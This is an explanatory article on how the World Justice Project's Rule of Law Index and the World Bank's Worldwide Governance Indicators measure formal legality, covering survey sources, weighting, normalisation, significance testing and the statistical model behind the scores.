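# How cross-national rule-of-law indices measure formal legality

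## Formal legality and the indices that claim to measure it

Formal legality is a set of requirements for the form and administration of law, whatever the law's content. Roughly, a country meets them when its government tells people what the law is, keeps it stable long enough for them to plan around it, and acts on it as written. Legal philosophers treat formal legality as part of the rule of law, and some treat it as nearly all of it. Since the late 1990s, several organisations have tried to score countries on the rule of law, mostly using surveys and expert judgements.

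Two hypothetical cases illustrate failures of formal legality. In the first, a finance ministry signs a decree doubling the duty on imported medicine but never publishes it in the official gazette. A pharmacist learns of the decree when customs officers hold her shipment at the port. In the second, another country has a publicly available statute that gives every shopkeeper the right to a licence within thirty days of applying, but licensing clerks ignore it. Some shopkeepers wait a year, and others pay a bribe and wait a week.

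The pharmacist had no way of knowing the rule and so could not obey it, even though the customs officers may be applying the decree exactly as written. The shopkeepers know their rule, but this doesn't help them because the clerks don't follow it. They may be worse off than if the statute did not exist, since some of them will have signed a lease relying on it. Formal legality does not concern whether the duty is too high or thirty days is too short.

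### Fuller's eight principles

The list that many later writers start from comes from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, in *The Morality of Law* (1964). Krygier (2015), in *Four Puzzles about the Rule of Law*, calls it the most influential account of its type. Fuller asks that laws be:

1. General: they lay down rules, as opposed to a string of one-off commands.
2. Public: the people they bind can find out what they are.
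3. Non-retroactive: they govern future conduct, not acts already done.
4. Comprehensible: people can understand what the rules ask of them.
5. Non-contradictory: no rule demands what another forbids.
6. Possible to perform: nobody has to do what nobody can do.
7. Relatively stable: they do not change all the time.
8. Congruent with their administration: officials carry out the rules as announced.

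Fuller holds that a system that fails totally on any one of these principles does not deserve to be called law. Short of total failure, legality is a matter of degree, which is why it makes sense to score it. Perfection on any principle is neither possible nor desirable. A state that never amended its tax code, for example, would have perfectly stable tax law but would be badly run.

Three of the eight requirements determine whether people can find out what the law is and rely on it. Publicity requires the state to make laws known to the people they bind. Stability requires that laws not change so often that people cannot plan by them. Congruence requires officials, from police officers and licensing clerks to judges, to follow the law as declared. A legal system can meet one of these requirements while failing another. For example, when customs officers faithfully enforce a secret decree,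 the system meets congruence but fails publicity.

### Formal, procedural and substantive conceptions

Not everyone thinks a list like Fuller's captures the rule of law. *Methodologies of Rule of Law Research* (Taekema, 2020) sets out the usual division between formal theories, which look only at features of legal rules, like clarity, and substantive theories, which also require the law to have a certain content, such as protection of individual rights. Writers often call these "thin" and "thick" accounts.

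Joseph Raz is the standard example of a formal theorist. He starts from the idea that "the law must be capable of guiding its subjects" and derives several principles from it fairly directly. Laws should be prospective, open and clear, because people cannot be guided by a rule that did not exist when they acted or that they cannot understand. Laws should be relatively stable for the same reason. Particular legal orders should follow general rules that are themselves open, clear and stable. So far, these principles are close to Fuller's.

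But Raz also has eight principles, and four of them concern courts: independent judges, fair hearings, judicial review and easy access. Taekema doubts that these follow from the idea that law should guide conduct. Raz argues that judges must be independent because there is no use in acting on the law if the courts will decide the case on some other ground. This is a good argument for congruence, since it shows that whoever settles disputes has to apply the rules, but it leaves open why that person must be an independent judge rather than, say, an administrator who answers to the government. Taekema suspects that Raz took the principle of independence from the legal systems he knew.

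Jeremy Waldron thinks the formal/substantive division misses the main element of the rule of law, which is procedure, meaning access to courts and fair treatment once there. He argues that when people say the rule of law is under threat in Islamabad or at Guantánamo, they are thinking much more of the independence of Pakistani judges and the due process rights of detainees than of clear drafting. Taekema points out that this is a claim about what ordinary people believe, and that Waldron supports it with media reports of extreme cases, seen from a legal culture unusually focused on courts. She suggests that people in Bulgaria or Romania might well think of corruption instead. Her objection weakens Waldron's evidence about popular opinion, but he could still be right that procedure matters.

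The usual reference for a substantive conception is *The Rule of Law* (2010) by the British judge Tom Bingham, which includes adequate protection of fundamental human rights among the requirements of the rule of law. On his view, a state that persecutes part of its population through clear and well-publicised statutes does not have the rule of law.

Anyone building an index has to choose a conception of the rule of law, explicitly or not. If a country publishes every statute, seldom amends them and enforces them exactly, but one statute bars a religious minority from owning land, an index of formal legality should put that country near the top, while an index built on Bingham's view should mark it down heavily. On Waldron's view, it would also matter whether a family that lost its farm could get a hearing before an impartial court that listened to its arguments. Such a hearing can reduce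 formal legality, because the court may read the statute in a new way and make the law harder to predict. If an index averages scores for predictability and for how much say litigants have in court, some countries will gain on one what they lose on the other, and the average won't show it.

The choice also affects how to read judicial independence, a standard and seemingly uncontroversial indicator in rule-of-law datasets. Krygier asks what it indicates. Several post-communist countries quickly gave their judges self-government and protection from outside interference, which made incompetent and corrupt holdovers from the old system impossible to remove. If the aim is to measure congruence, it would be safer to ask whether judges apply the law than whether they can be dismissed.

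Krygier objects more generally that lists start with the wrong question. He would first ask what the rule of law is for, and his rough answer is that it exists where law constrains power well enough that arbitrary exercises of power are relatively uncommon. A country might meet all eight of Fuller's criteria and still have laws that powerful people override or that serve no good purpose. Krygier says such a country has law, but the law doesn't rule. Taekema responds that any theory has to say what the rule of law consists of, so some list is bound to appear. For formal legality alone, the disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Fuller's congruence criterion already covers whether officials keep to the rules, which is a good part of Krygier's concern. But it largely leaves out private power, such as that of an employer or militia the law fails to reach.

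### Perception data, and law on paper versus law in practice

An index combines many separate indicators into a single score. A cross-national index does this the same way for many countries, so readers can compare Denmark with Venezuela, for example.

An index could draw its data from legal texts, for example by checking whether each constitution obliges the state to publish its statutes, or by counting how often a parliament amended its labour code. Checking the constitution shows the de jure position, meaning what the law says, while the de facto position is what happens in practice. The licensing office with its thirty-day rule is in order de jure but not de facto.

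The best-known indices rely mainly on perception data, meaning judgements and experiences that households, firms or experts report in answer to questions, rather than on administrative records or legal texts. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025), written by the World Bank team behind one of these indices, gives several reasons for this. People act on what they expect officials to do, so their expectations matter in themselves. Some things, especially corruption, leave little paper trail. Citizens may keep reporting intimidation in the courts even where laws guarantee equal access to justice, and only their reports reveal the problem. Finally, a government that wants a better score can change a law on a checklist more easily than the opinions of outside respondents.

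Perceptions have well-known faults too. Jiang and colleagues note that ideology, expectations and recent events can all influence answers. The choice of respondents also matters. According to the World Bank's *Frequently Asked Questions*, experts can judge institutions that most citizens never deal with and are less likely to hold back on sensitive subjects, but they are a narrower group and their judgements may overlap with those of other experts.

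These strengths and weaknesses affect the three demands differently. Congruence is almost by definition a de facto matter, so asking people who deal with officials is a natural way to measure it. Survey answers about stability are a proxy for something researchers could count, because amendments have dates. Publicity is harder to survey. Respondents can report that the law is hard to obtain or understand, but they cannot report a secret decree they have never heard of, and if the decree is rarely enforced, most of them never will hear of it.

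### The two main indices

The World Justice Project, an independent advocacy group based in the United States, produces the Rule of Law Index, which has grown from six countries in 2008 to 143 countries and jurisdictions. The latest edition, published on 21 October 2026, uses more than 215,000 household surveys and 3,400 surveys of practitioners and experts, according to The Straits Times article *S'pore rises to 14th spot in global rule of law ranking* (2026). Denmark ranked first and Venezuela last. The World Justice Project wants the index to encourage reform and guide development programmes, and says that businesses also use it to assess risk.

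The World Justice Project's Rule of Law Index openly takes a substantive approach, with a definition of the rule of law that includes just laws. It scores eight factors. Four concern how a government behaves: whether anything constrains its powers, how corrupt it is, how open it is, and whether it respects fundamental rights. The other four are order and security, the enforcement of regulations, and the civil and criminal justice systems. The Project says that it weights all eight equally to allow for different definitions of the rule of law. But equal weighting doesn't really accommodate a strictly formal definition, which would give fundamental rights no weight at all.

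The Worldwide Governance Indicators are older and broader. The World Bank first published them in 1999, and they now cover more than 200 economies on six dimensions of governance, including Rule of Law. According to the World Bank's *What's new in the World Development Indicators, October 2026* (2026), the figures run through 2025. The Bank combines 35 existing sources, of which 14 are surveys of households and firms and 21 are expert assessments. It recommends the scores as a first look at how countries compare and at broad trends, but warns that they are often too coarse to guide the design of particular reforms.

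The Bank defines its Rule of Law dimension as perceptions of how far "agents" respect and follow the rules of society, and names contract enforcement, property rights, the police, the courts and the likelihood of crime and violence. Some of this is congruence. But "agents" includes private individuals as well as officials, and the definition does not mention whether laws are public or how often they change. Neither organisation claims to measure formal legality separately.

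### Three ways a score can be valid

Whether a score measures what its name promises is a question of validity, and researchers break the question into parts.

A score has good content validity when the questions behind it cover the whole concept and nothing else. A measure of publicity that asked only whether statutes are online would leave out citizens without internet access. A measure of formal legality that counted burglaries would include something that is not on Fuller's list. The same questions can therefore have good content validity for a substantive conception of the rule of law and poor content validity for a formal one.

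A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same thing. The World Justice Project checks for this by comparing its scores with outside sources, including Freedom House's ratings of political freedom and V-Dem, a large academic dataset on democracy. Agreement is evidence of validity only to the extent that the measures are independent. The World Justice Project's surveys are among the 35 sources of the Worldwide Governance Indicators, so some agreement between those two is to be expected.

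Discriminant validity, by contrast, requires a measure to differ from measures of different things. If a score for congruence ranked countries in almost exactly the same order as a score for national wealth, one would suspect that respondents were reporting a general impression of how well the country does, whatever the question. This is hard to test for governance because the different things being measured really do tend to go together. Jiang and colleagues expect the Bank's six dimensions to move together across countries, partly because, for instance, good policy is easier to make in a stable country, and partly because many of the same sources feed more than one dimension. A high correlation between two of the scores does not by itself show which explanation accounts for it.

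## From survey answers to a country score in the World Justice Project Index

A country's score depends on who answered the questions, when they answered, and what the World Justice Project did with the answers. The 2025 edition used more than 550 variables to score 143 countries and jurisdictions. The account below follows the project's *Methodology* (2025) for that edition.

### Who answers

The larger of the Project's two surveys is a poll of the general public. Local polling companies interview about 1,000 people per country, face to face, online or by telephone. The questionnaire has 127 questions about what people think of their institutions and another 213 about their experiences, such as dealing with an official, having a dispute or suffering a crime. Polls are expensive, so the Project polls each country only every few years.

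The other survey goes to experts every year between February and June. Its four questionnaires cover civil and commercial law, criminal and constitutional law, labour law, and public health. Besides closed questions, the survey contains hypothetical cases with very detailed facts, so that a lawyer in Peru and a lawyer in Japan are judging the same situation. In 2025 the Project collected about 4,100 of these surveys, or about 29 per country. If they divide evenly among the four questionnaires, about seven people per country would answer a question that appears in only one of them.

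If 29 experts were a random sample and split evenly on a yes-or-no question, the 90 percent margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way, compared with less than 3 points for a poll of 1,000. Averaging over many questions narrows the margin only partly, because the same few people answer many of them. The experts are also not a random sample, because the Project finds them in the directories of law firms, universities and non-governmental organisations, and through referrals from people it already knows.

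The World Justice Project leaves judges, prosecutors and other officials out of its expert survey because it wants the views of people who represent clients in the system or study it. This matters for measuring congruence, since the head of a licensing office may know best how often clerks miss their thirty-day deadline, though he also has the strongest reason to lie about it.

Language narrows the pool further. The World Justice Project offers the expert questionnaires in Arabic, English, French, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Thai, so a lawyer in Chengdu has to answer in a foreign language. Chinese lawyers who can do so comfortably probably have more foreign clients than most of their colleagues.

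### From an answer to a number

Staff first discard incomplete surveys, suspicious surveys and outliers (answers unusually far from the average). They then convert each remaining answer to a number from 0 (weakest adherence to the rule of law) to 1 (strongest).

Suppose ten experts answer an invented question, "How often do licensing clerks keep to the legal deadline?" "Always" counts as 1, "often" as 2/3, "rarely" as 1/3 and "never" as 0. Three experts choose "always", three "often", three "rarely" and one "never". Their points add up to 6, so the simple average is 0.60.

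The Project then rescales this average by the Min-Max method, with 2015 as the base year. The standard formula is:

normalised score = (x − min) / (max − min)

Here x is the country's average on the question, and min and max are the lowest and highest country averages in 2015. If those were 0.30 and 0.90, the invented country, with an average of 0.60, scores (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50. Keeping the 2015 endpoints fixed makes scores from different years comparable. If the endpoints moved every year, a country could appear to improve because the worst country got worse.

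A normalised score is therefore relative. The 0.50 means that the country stands halfway between the worst and best scores of 2015, not that clerks meet the deadline half the time.

Rescaling also stretches some questions more than others. Suppose one of the ten experts moves from "often" to "rarely". The raw average falls by 0.033, and with the endpoints above the normalised score falls by 0.056. If country averages on this question had ranged only from 0.50 to 0.70 in 2015, the same change would lower the normalised score by 0.167. Questions on which countries barely differ are thus stretched to the same scale as the rest, which also magnifies the noise in their answers.

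### How much each part counts

The Project next averages the questions into 44 sub-factors (some have an intermediate grouping), the sub-factors into eight factors, and the factors into the overall score. Each step is usually a simple average. For example, "Publicized laws and government data" is one of four sub-factors of open government, which is one of eight factors, so its weight is 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32, or about 3.1 percent of the overall score.

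The table gives the same calculation for every factor, using the sub-factors listed in the World Justice Project's *WJP Rule of Law Index 2025* (2025). The last three columns show where the data come from, according to the World Justice Project.

| Factor | Sub-factors | Weight of each sub-factor in the overall score | Experts | Households | Third parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints on government powers | 6 | 2.1% | 66.7% | 31.3% | 2.1% |
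| Absence of corruption | 4 | 3.1% | 64.5% | 35.5% | 0% |
| Open government | 4 | 3.1% | 58.0% | 29.5% | 12.5% |
| Fundamental rights | 8 | 1.6% | 75.6% | 22.6% | 1.8% |
| Order and security | 3 | 4.2% | 11.1% | 34.4% | 54.4% |
| Regulatory enforcement | 5 | 2.5% | 76.0% | 24.0% | 0% |
| Civil justice | 7 | 1.8% | 93.6% | 6.4% | 0% |
| Criminal justice | 7 | 1.8% | 77.1% | 22.9% | 0% |

The factors have equal weights, but their sub-factors have quite unequal ones. The control of crime has more weight than the publication of laws, and the stability of laws has no sub-factor of its own. Some matters also count twice. Due process for people accused of crimes is a sub-factor of both fundamental rights and criminal justice, which gives it about 3.3 percent of the total weight. The freedom of the media, parties and individuals to comment on government policy without fear is a sub-factor of both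 constraints on government powers and fundamental rights, with the same definition in each, and has about 3.6 percent of the total weight.

Publicised laws make up 3.1 percent of the overall score, which is very little for someone interested in formal legality. If a government stopped publishing most of its decrees and its score for publicised laws halved from 0.80 to 0.40, its open government score would fall by 0.10 and its overall score by 0.0125. The Project rounds scores to two decimals, so a reader would see a drop of 0.01 or 0.02 and would have to look up the sub-factor to find out why.

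Averaging also lets strong scores offset weak ones. Uruguay ranks 22nd overall in the 2026 edition and between 15th and 32nd on seven of the eight factors, but 78th on order and security, as Caras y Caretas' *Uruguay se ubica en el puesto 22 de ranking mundial* (2026) reports.

The Project's framework also has a ninth factor, informal justice, which the Project leaves out of the scores because it cannot compare such systems across countries. The score therefore leaves out much of the law that people encounter in places where customary or religious bodies settle most disputes.

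### How old the answers are

Experts supply about 65 percent of the data by weight, households 26 percent and third parties 9 percent. Only the expert data are new for every country every year. Where the Project has not run a new household poll, it reuses the old answers unchanged.

For 76 of the 143 countries in the 2025 edition, the latest household poll dates from 2018 or earlier, by a count of the country table in the World Justice Project's methodology. Cambodia's dates from 2014, while all 27 members of the European Union had a poll in 2024. China's household data come from 508 people in Shanghai, Beijing and Guangzhou in 2018, so they include nobody from rural China. Rwanda's come from 316 people in Kigali, also in 2018.

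In some countries the state has changed since the poll. Pollsters interviewed Afghans in 2019, two years before the Taliban took power, and people in Myanmar in 2018, before the 2021 coup. They last polled Ukraine in 2017, in Kyiv, Kharkiv and Odesa.

The Project used to poll only the three largest cities in each country and is now moving to nationally representative samples. It reports that 115 countries have had a national poll, but its own table lists only 97. Eighteen of those have had two, so the 115 seems to be a count of polls instead of countries. Two of the remaining 46 places are Singapore and Hong Kong, where a city poll covers the whole population. In the other 44, the household answers still come only from large cities, where people live closer to courts and government offices than villagers do.

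If conditions in a country worsen by 0.10 on every question but only the experts are surveyed again, its overall score falls by about 0.065. The rest of the drop appears only after a new poll and new third-party data. The factor score for civil justice can reflect almost all of a change within a year because nearly all of its data come from experts, while the score for order and security can hardly change until third parties publish new figures.

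Ethiopia's overall score, for example, fell from 0.38 in 2023 to 0.36 in 2025, and the country ranks 133rd in 2026, according to allAfrica's *Entrenched Authoritarianism* (2026). The only household poll behind the 2025 score took place in 2017, in Addis Ababa and two other cities, before the war in Tigray. The fall must therefore come from the experts and third-party data alone, and a new poll might well lower the score.

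The World Justice Project describes the household and third-party data as an anchor for the expert answers. This is partly justified, because courts and licensing offices usually change slowly and an old poll of 1,000 people can keep a score from changing with the mood of a couple of dozen lawyers. But the argument is weak for countries that have had a coup or a war.

When a new poll arrives, several years of change enter the score at once, along with the effects of any change in polling methods. In the press release on which Curierul Național's *România se clasează pe locul 45 din 143* (2026) is based, the Project reports that Poland has improved by 4.22 percent since 2023, the largest three-year improvement in the world, and attributes this to the recovery of democratic checks. That may be right, but some of the improvement could come from asking different people. During those three years,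 the Project added a 2024 poll of 5,252 people across Poland to a 2018 poll of 1,000 people in Warsaw, Krakow and Lodz.

### When a change counts as a change

Since answers vary by chance, the World Justice Project tests whether each country's yearly change on each factor is larger than chance would produce. It does so in three steps:

1. Subtract last year's factor score from this year's.
2. Pool the respondents of both years and draw 100 random samples from the pool, each as large as the original and with replacement, so that one person can appear more than once. Compute the score for each sample. The spread of these 100 scores gives the standard error, a measure of how much the score would vary if the Project had happened to reach other people. This technique is called bootstrapping.
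3. Compare the change with the standard error in a t-test, and mark it as significant if a change that large would occur by chance less than 10 percent of the time.

A single asterisk next to a country is weak evidence of change because a 10 percent threshold is lenient for so many tests. With 143 countries and eight factors, there are 1,144 comparisons, so a well-calibrated test would mark about 114 changes as significant even if nothing had changed anywhere.

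The test also accounts only for chance in the selection of respondents. It can't detect a question that measures the wrong thing, or a group of experts who all overlook the same problem. When an old poll is carried forward, its answers are identical in both years and can't reflect real changes. The Project admits that it may miss small changes for this reason, and because some countries have few experts. It also reminds returning experts of their answers from the year before, which reduces random variation but probably makes some repeat an answer they would otherwise have revised.

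The best-known result of each edition, the share of countries that declined, doesn't depend on the test. In October 2025, the World Justice Project's *Global Rule of Law Recession Accelerates as Authoritarian Trend Deepens* put that share at 68 percent, up from 57 percent a year earlier. Of the 142 countries with scores for both years, the table in the 2025 report lists 93 with a fall, 40 with a rise and nine at 0.0 percent. Ninety-three is only 65 percent of 142, so the 68 percent must include some falls that round to zero. Another 24 countries lost less than half a percent. Denmark's score, for instance, fell by about 0.002 points.

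These tiny falls are too small to show much about Denmark, but they are some evidence of a worldwide decline. If they were only noise, about as many countries would rise as fall, and a split of about two to one would be very unlikely. This inference assumes that errors in different countries are unrelated, which would be false if a year of bad political news made lawyers everywhere gloomier.

### The 2022 audit

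The Project periodically invites the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, to check its statistics. Kovacic and Caperna (2022) carried out the latest audit, which covers the 2021 edition. They looked for gaps, errors and odd distributions in the data, and checked whether the correlations among the variables justify grouping them into these factors and sub-factors. They also varied the Project's modelling choices, including the importance of the household poll and the size of its sample, to see how far scores and ranks moved. The World Justice Project quotes their conclusion that the framework has "good statistical coherence and a robust structure".

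In earlier audits, the Centre's auditors tested coherence with principal component analysis, which looks for a single underlying quantity that accounts for most of the variation in several measures. In the World Justice Project's *Statistical Audit* (2012), they used it to compare the conceptual framework with the pattern in the data. In the audit published by the World Justice Project (2014), one component per dimension captured from 58 percent of the variation (order and security) to 88 percent (absence of corruption). Where respondents report honest police, they thus tend to report honest judges and legislators too, so it makes sense to average the answers.

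The correlation between the factors matters because an average of unrelated things would be hard to interpret, but it doesn't establish that the factors measure the rule of law. Height, shoe size and arm length would pass the same test, even if someone labelled their average "legality". The 2022 audit also covers an edition from five years ago, so it doesn't show that a later edition with fewer experts would pass.

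### The 2026 edition

The Project still covers 143 countries and jurisdictions, but in the edition of 21 October 2026 the number of expert surveys fell from about 4,100 to about 3,400 (about 24 per country). Other things being equal, the margins of error on expert answers are about 10 percent wider than in 2025.

Scores fell in 62 percent of countries and rose in 38 percent, according to Libertad Digital's *El 62 % de países del mundo sufre un deterioro* (2026). The balance is less negative than in 2025, but declines have outnumbered improvements for nine years in a row. In the table below, the scores, 2025 ranks and poll details come from the Project's 2025 documents. The 2026 ranks come from Libertad Digital, from Caras y Caretas for Uruguay, from The Indian Express' *WJP Rule of Law Index 2026* (2026) for India and from Khaama Press' *Afghanistan Ranks 142nd in 2026 Rule of Law Index*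 (2026) for Afghanistan.

| Country | Latest poll in the 2025 edition | 2025 score | 2025 rank | 2026 rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 2024, national, 2,522 people | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| Uruguay | 2018, national, 1,000 people | 0.72 | 23 | 22 |
| United States | 2021, national, 1,258 people | 0.68 | 27 | 30 |
| India | 2018, national, 1,059 people | 0.49 | 86 | 88 |
| China | 2018, three cities, 508 people | 0.48 | 92 | 92 |
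| Russia | 2018, national, 1,000 people | 0.41 | 119 | 121 |
| Afghanistan | 2019, national, 3,019 people | 0.31 | 142 | 142 |
| Venezuela | 2018, national, 1,015 people | 0.26 | 143 | 143 |

Ranks exaggerate small differences in the middle of the list. In 2025 eight countries, ranked 76th to 83rd, all scored 0.50. The United States lost three places in 2026 when its score fell 1.8 percent to 0.67, according to La Opinión's *Índice mundial alerta sobre retroceso del Estado de derecho* (2026). Its sharpest fall was in civil justice, where it dropped ten places to 47th. Since experts supply 94 percent of the data for that factor, the drop almost entirely reflects reports from lawyers and academics rather than litigants.

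Some published figures are unreliable. The Indian Express's top-ten table gives Denmark 0.95, while Radio Nacional's *Shteti i së drejtës, Shqipëria humbet 4 vende në renditjen botërore* (2026) gives 0.90, in line with the Project's earlier scores. The higher figure is probably Denmark's score on one of the eight factors. The same table puts New Zealand fourth, but the accompanying article names Sweden. Libertad Digital puts Mexico 12th, which is impossible for a country that ranked 121st the year before and whose score then fell another 2.7 percent. The Project's own tables are a safer source for scores.

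Both newspapers also report that 86 percent of countries have suffered a sustained five-year decline in the rule of law. The Project actually claimed, in the release that Curierul Național reprints, that 86 percent declined in at least one of three factors: constraints on government powers, open government or fundamental rights. That condition is much easier to meet. If "sustained decline" only meant a lower score than five years ago, and each factor independently had an even chance of falling, 87.5 percent of countries would be expected to show at least one decline. The expected share would be lower because the factors tend to move together, and lower again if "sustained" had a stricter meaning. Even so, the 86 percent figure is a poor guide to how many countries have got worse overall.

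## Combining many sources in the Worldwide Governance Indicators

The Worldwide Governance Indicators use a statistical model to combine 35 sources, some of them from other parts of the World Bank, into one score per country for each of six dimensions. The Rule of Law dimension is the closest to formal legality, although some of the most relevant questions are in the other five.

### What goes into the Rule of Law dimension

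Until 2025, the World Bank defined the rule-of-law dimension as perceptions of how far "agents" have confidence in the rules of society and abide by them. The definition now refers to how far agents respect and follow those rules. The World Bank's *Rule of Law*, which lists the indicators for the 2025 revision, has 88 entries from 27 of the 35 sources. Two of those 27 sources ended years ago and count only towards older scores.

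| Subject | Examples from the list | Bearing on formal legality |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Whether contracts are enforceable; the risk that the state alters its own contracts | Congruence, in part |
| Property | Expropriation; protection of patents; access to land for the rural poor | Congruence, where the state takes property against its own law |
| Police | Confidence in the local police; whether complaints about police abuse have any effect | Congruence, indirectly |
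| Courts | Independence, fairness and speed; whether judges give reasons | Congruence |
| Crime | Theft and assault; the cost of crime to business | None |
| Rights | Torture, disappearance, arbitrary political arrest | Mostly substantive |

The Asian Barometer, a household survey, includes the most direct questions about congruence. They cover how often government leaders break the law or abuse their power, and whether the courts can do anything when leaders break the law. But the survey covers only 16 economies. Fourteen of the 88 entries cover only whether people trust the police or the courts, which is harder to interpret. A shopkeeper may trust the police because officers follow the law, or because they break it to beat up thieves. Another 18 or so entries concern crime and personal safety.

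No indicator on the list measures whether the state publishes its laws or how often it changes them. The Bank counts indicators that come closer to these demands under other dimensions. A question on whether African citizens can get hold of legislative documents counts towards Voice and Accountability, as does the World Justice Project's open government factor, which contains the sub-factor on publicised laws. A World Economic Forum question on whether the government keeps policy stable counts towards Political Stability, and S&P Global's ratings of policy instability and inconsistent taxation count towards Regulatory Quality. Secret ministry decrees would therefore lower a country's score mainly under Voice and Accountability, if at all.

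### One reading per source

Before running the model, the team converts every question to a 0-to-1 scale. An answer of 2 on a scale from 1 to 4 becomes (2 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.33. The minimum and maximum come from the questionnaire's scale, whereas the World Justice Project uses the lowest and highest country averages of 2015.

The team then averages each source's questions within a dimension, so each source supplies a single number and a long questionnaire has no advantage. As a result, narrow sources can matter a lot. In Rule of Law, the security firm Crisis24's single crime rating enters as one source, as do the Economist Intelligence Unit's ten ratings combined, which cover subjects from confiscation to the fairness of trials.

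These numbers still aren't comparable across sources. One organisation may give nearly every country between 6 and 10 out of 10, while another uses the whole scale, so an 8 is an ordinary score from the first but an excellent one from the second.

### The Unobserved Components Model

The Bank deals with this through the Unobserved Components Model. Its starting point is that nobody can observe the rule of law in a country directly, but every source gives a noisy signal of it. Jiang and colleagues write the model as:

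y(c,k,t) = α(k) + β(k) × (g(c,t) + ε(c,k,t))

Here y is the score that source k gives country c in year t, and g is the true level of governance, which the model estimates. The term ε is the source's error, with variance σ²(k). It includes both ordinary mistakes, such as a poll that happened to reach unusually angry people, and the error that arises because any one question captures only part of the concept. The constant α(k) is the score the source gives a country with g = 0, and β(k) is how much its scores rise when g rises by one. Across countries, g has a standard deviation of 1, and most values fall between −2.5 and 2.5.

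Subtracting α from a source's number and dividing by β turns it into a reading on the common scale, equal to g + ε. The estimate of g is a weighted sum of these readings. When the global mean μ is 0, the weight of source k is:

w(k) = (1/σ²(k)) / (1 + the sum of 1/σ² over all the country's sources)

Suppose three sources cover a country, with the invented figures below.

| Source | Raw number | α | β | Reading | Error variance | 1/σ² | Weight |
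|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk firm | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Expert panel | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Household poll | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.125 |

The values of 1/σ² add up to 7, so the denominator is 8. The estimate is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.675. Its standard deviation is 1 divided by the square root of the same denominator, or about 0.35. The Bank's 90 percent range extends 1.64 standard deviations either way, which gives about 0.10 to 1.25. With these three sources, the country is probably above the world average, but it could be barely above it or among the best.

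The weights add up to 0.875 rather than 1. The remaining 0.125 goes to the global mean, so the model pulls every country's estimate towards the average, and more strongly when it has little information. If a country's only source has an error variance of 1, its estimate is half that source's score. A score of −2, near the bottom of the world, becomes −1. This is sensible, since an extreme score from one weak source is likely to be partly error, but it makes badly governed countries that few organisations study look better than they are.

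A score can also move when nothing in the country has changed. If the household poll in the example ended, the estimate would rise from 0.675 to about 0.74, because the poll is the least favourable source.

When the global mean μ isn't zero, the model subtracts μ from each reading, weights the differences and adds μ back. With μ = 0.1, the example gives 0.6875. The global mean has little effect on the estimate for a country with several good sources.

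### Why agreement earns weight

The weights depend on the sources' error variances, which nobody can measure directly because the true level of the rule of law, g, is unobserved. Jiang and colleagues infer the error variances from how closely the sources agree. They assume that the errors of different sources are unrelated, so two sources move together only because both respond to g. A source that agrees closely with the others must then contain little error.

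In practice, the Worldwide Governance Indicators use the one common factor that best explains the correlations among their sources. If λ is a source's correlation with that factor, its error variance is 1/λ² − 1. A correlation of 0.89 gives an error variance of about 0.25, and a correlation of 0.71 gives about 1.

For Rule of Law, the Worldwide Governance Indicators first combine seven sources with broad worldwide coverage: the Economist Intelligence Unit, Freedom House, the World Economic Forum's survey of executives, the Gallup World Poll, the PRS Group, V-Dem and S&P Global. The model then fits the other sources, such as Afrobarometer, to those estimates. Five of the seven are expert assessments, and three of those come from firms that sell risk ratings. An African household poll therefore gets a high weight if its answers match the views of risk analysts, executives, academics and Gallup's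 respondents. The model treats disagreement as error, even when villagers know something about their local courts that the other sources miss.

The method gives sources more weight when they share errors. Suppose two risk firms and a household poll all have a true error variance of 1, but the firms' analysts read the same newspapers, so half of each firm's error variance is common to both. The firms then correlate at 0.75 with each other and at 0.5 with the poll. Under the model, this pattern can only mean that the firms are more accurate, so their error variance is estimated at 0.33 and the poll's at 2. Each firm gets a weight of 0.4 and the poll gets 0.07. The poll should have the largest weight of the three, because it doesn't share the firms' errors.

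The model would also understate the margin of error, giving a standard deviation of 0.37 when the real one is 0.63. Its 90 percent range would contain the true value only about two-thirds of the time. Adding more sources that miss the same things would narrow the range further without making the estimate much more accurate.

How much of this happens in the real data is unclear. Jiang and colleagues exclude expert assessments that explicitly draw on existing sources, but that rule can't exclude analysts who read the same press or talk to the same lawyers in the capital.

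Three tests of the Worldwide Governance Indicators were run in response to common criticisms. Leaving out one source at a time gave scores that correlated with the originals at 0.96 or more. Weighting all sources equally gave correlations of at least 0.97 for 2024. Dropping old answers, instead of carrying them forward until a source publishes new ones, gave correlations above 0.99 and made the standard errors for Rule of Law 5.9 percent larger. These results make it unlikely that one source or the choice of weights drives the general ordering of countries. But the tests can't detect a mistake that sources share. If both newspaper-reading firms make the same mistake, removing one leaves the other's mistake in the scores.

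The indicators also contain more carried-forward answers than the third test suggests. The World Justice Project reuses old household polls in its scores, and the Bank treats those scores as new data for the year. The 2019 Afghan polls could therefore still affect the Bank's later scores for Afghanistan, even if the Bank itself stopped carrying anything forward.

### The December 2025 revision

In 2025 a different team at the World Bank took over the indicators. In December the team changed both the model and the data and recalculated every score back to 1996.

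The old model let α, β and the error variances differ every year and assumed that the global mean was zero each year. If every country had improved by the same amount, no score would have changed. The revised model keeps each source's parameters fixed over time and lets the global mean vary, as long as it averages zero over 1996–2024. This makes scores from different years easier to compare, but a source that deteriorates keeps its old weight until the next major update.

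The revision also added an absolute scale from 0 to 100. The team invented two countries, one with the highest possible mark from every source with worldwide coverage and one with the lowest. It ran both through the model and placed real countries between them:

absolute score = 100 × (g − g of the worst case) / (g of the best case − g of the worst case)

If the worst case were −3.2 and the best 2.3, the country from the worked example would score about 70, with a range from 60 to 81. An average country would score 58, and the actual world average for Rule of Law is in the upper fifties. No country scores 0 or 100, and no country's range for Rule of Law reaches either value.

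The scale is "absolute" only in that its endpoints don't depend on how other countries perform; they still depend on the questionnaires. To score 100 on Rule of Law, a country would need, among other things, every Gallup respondent to have confidence in the police and none to have been robbed. Neither is part of formal legality, and people might all report confidence in the police because they are afraid to give any other answer.

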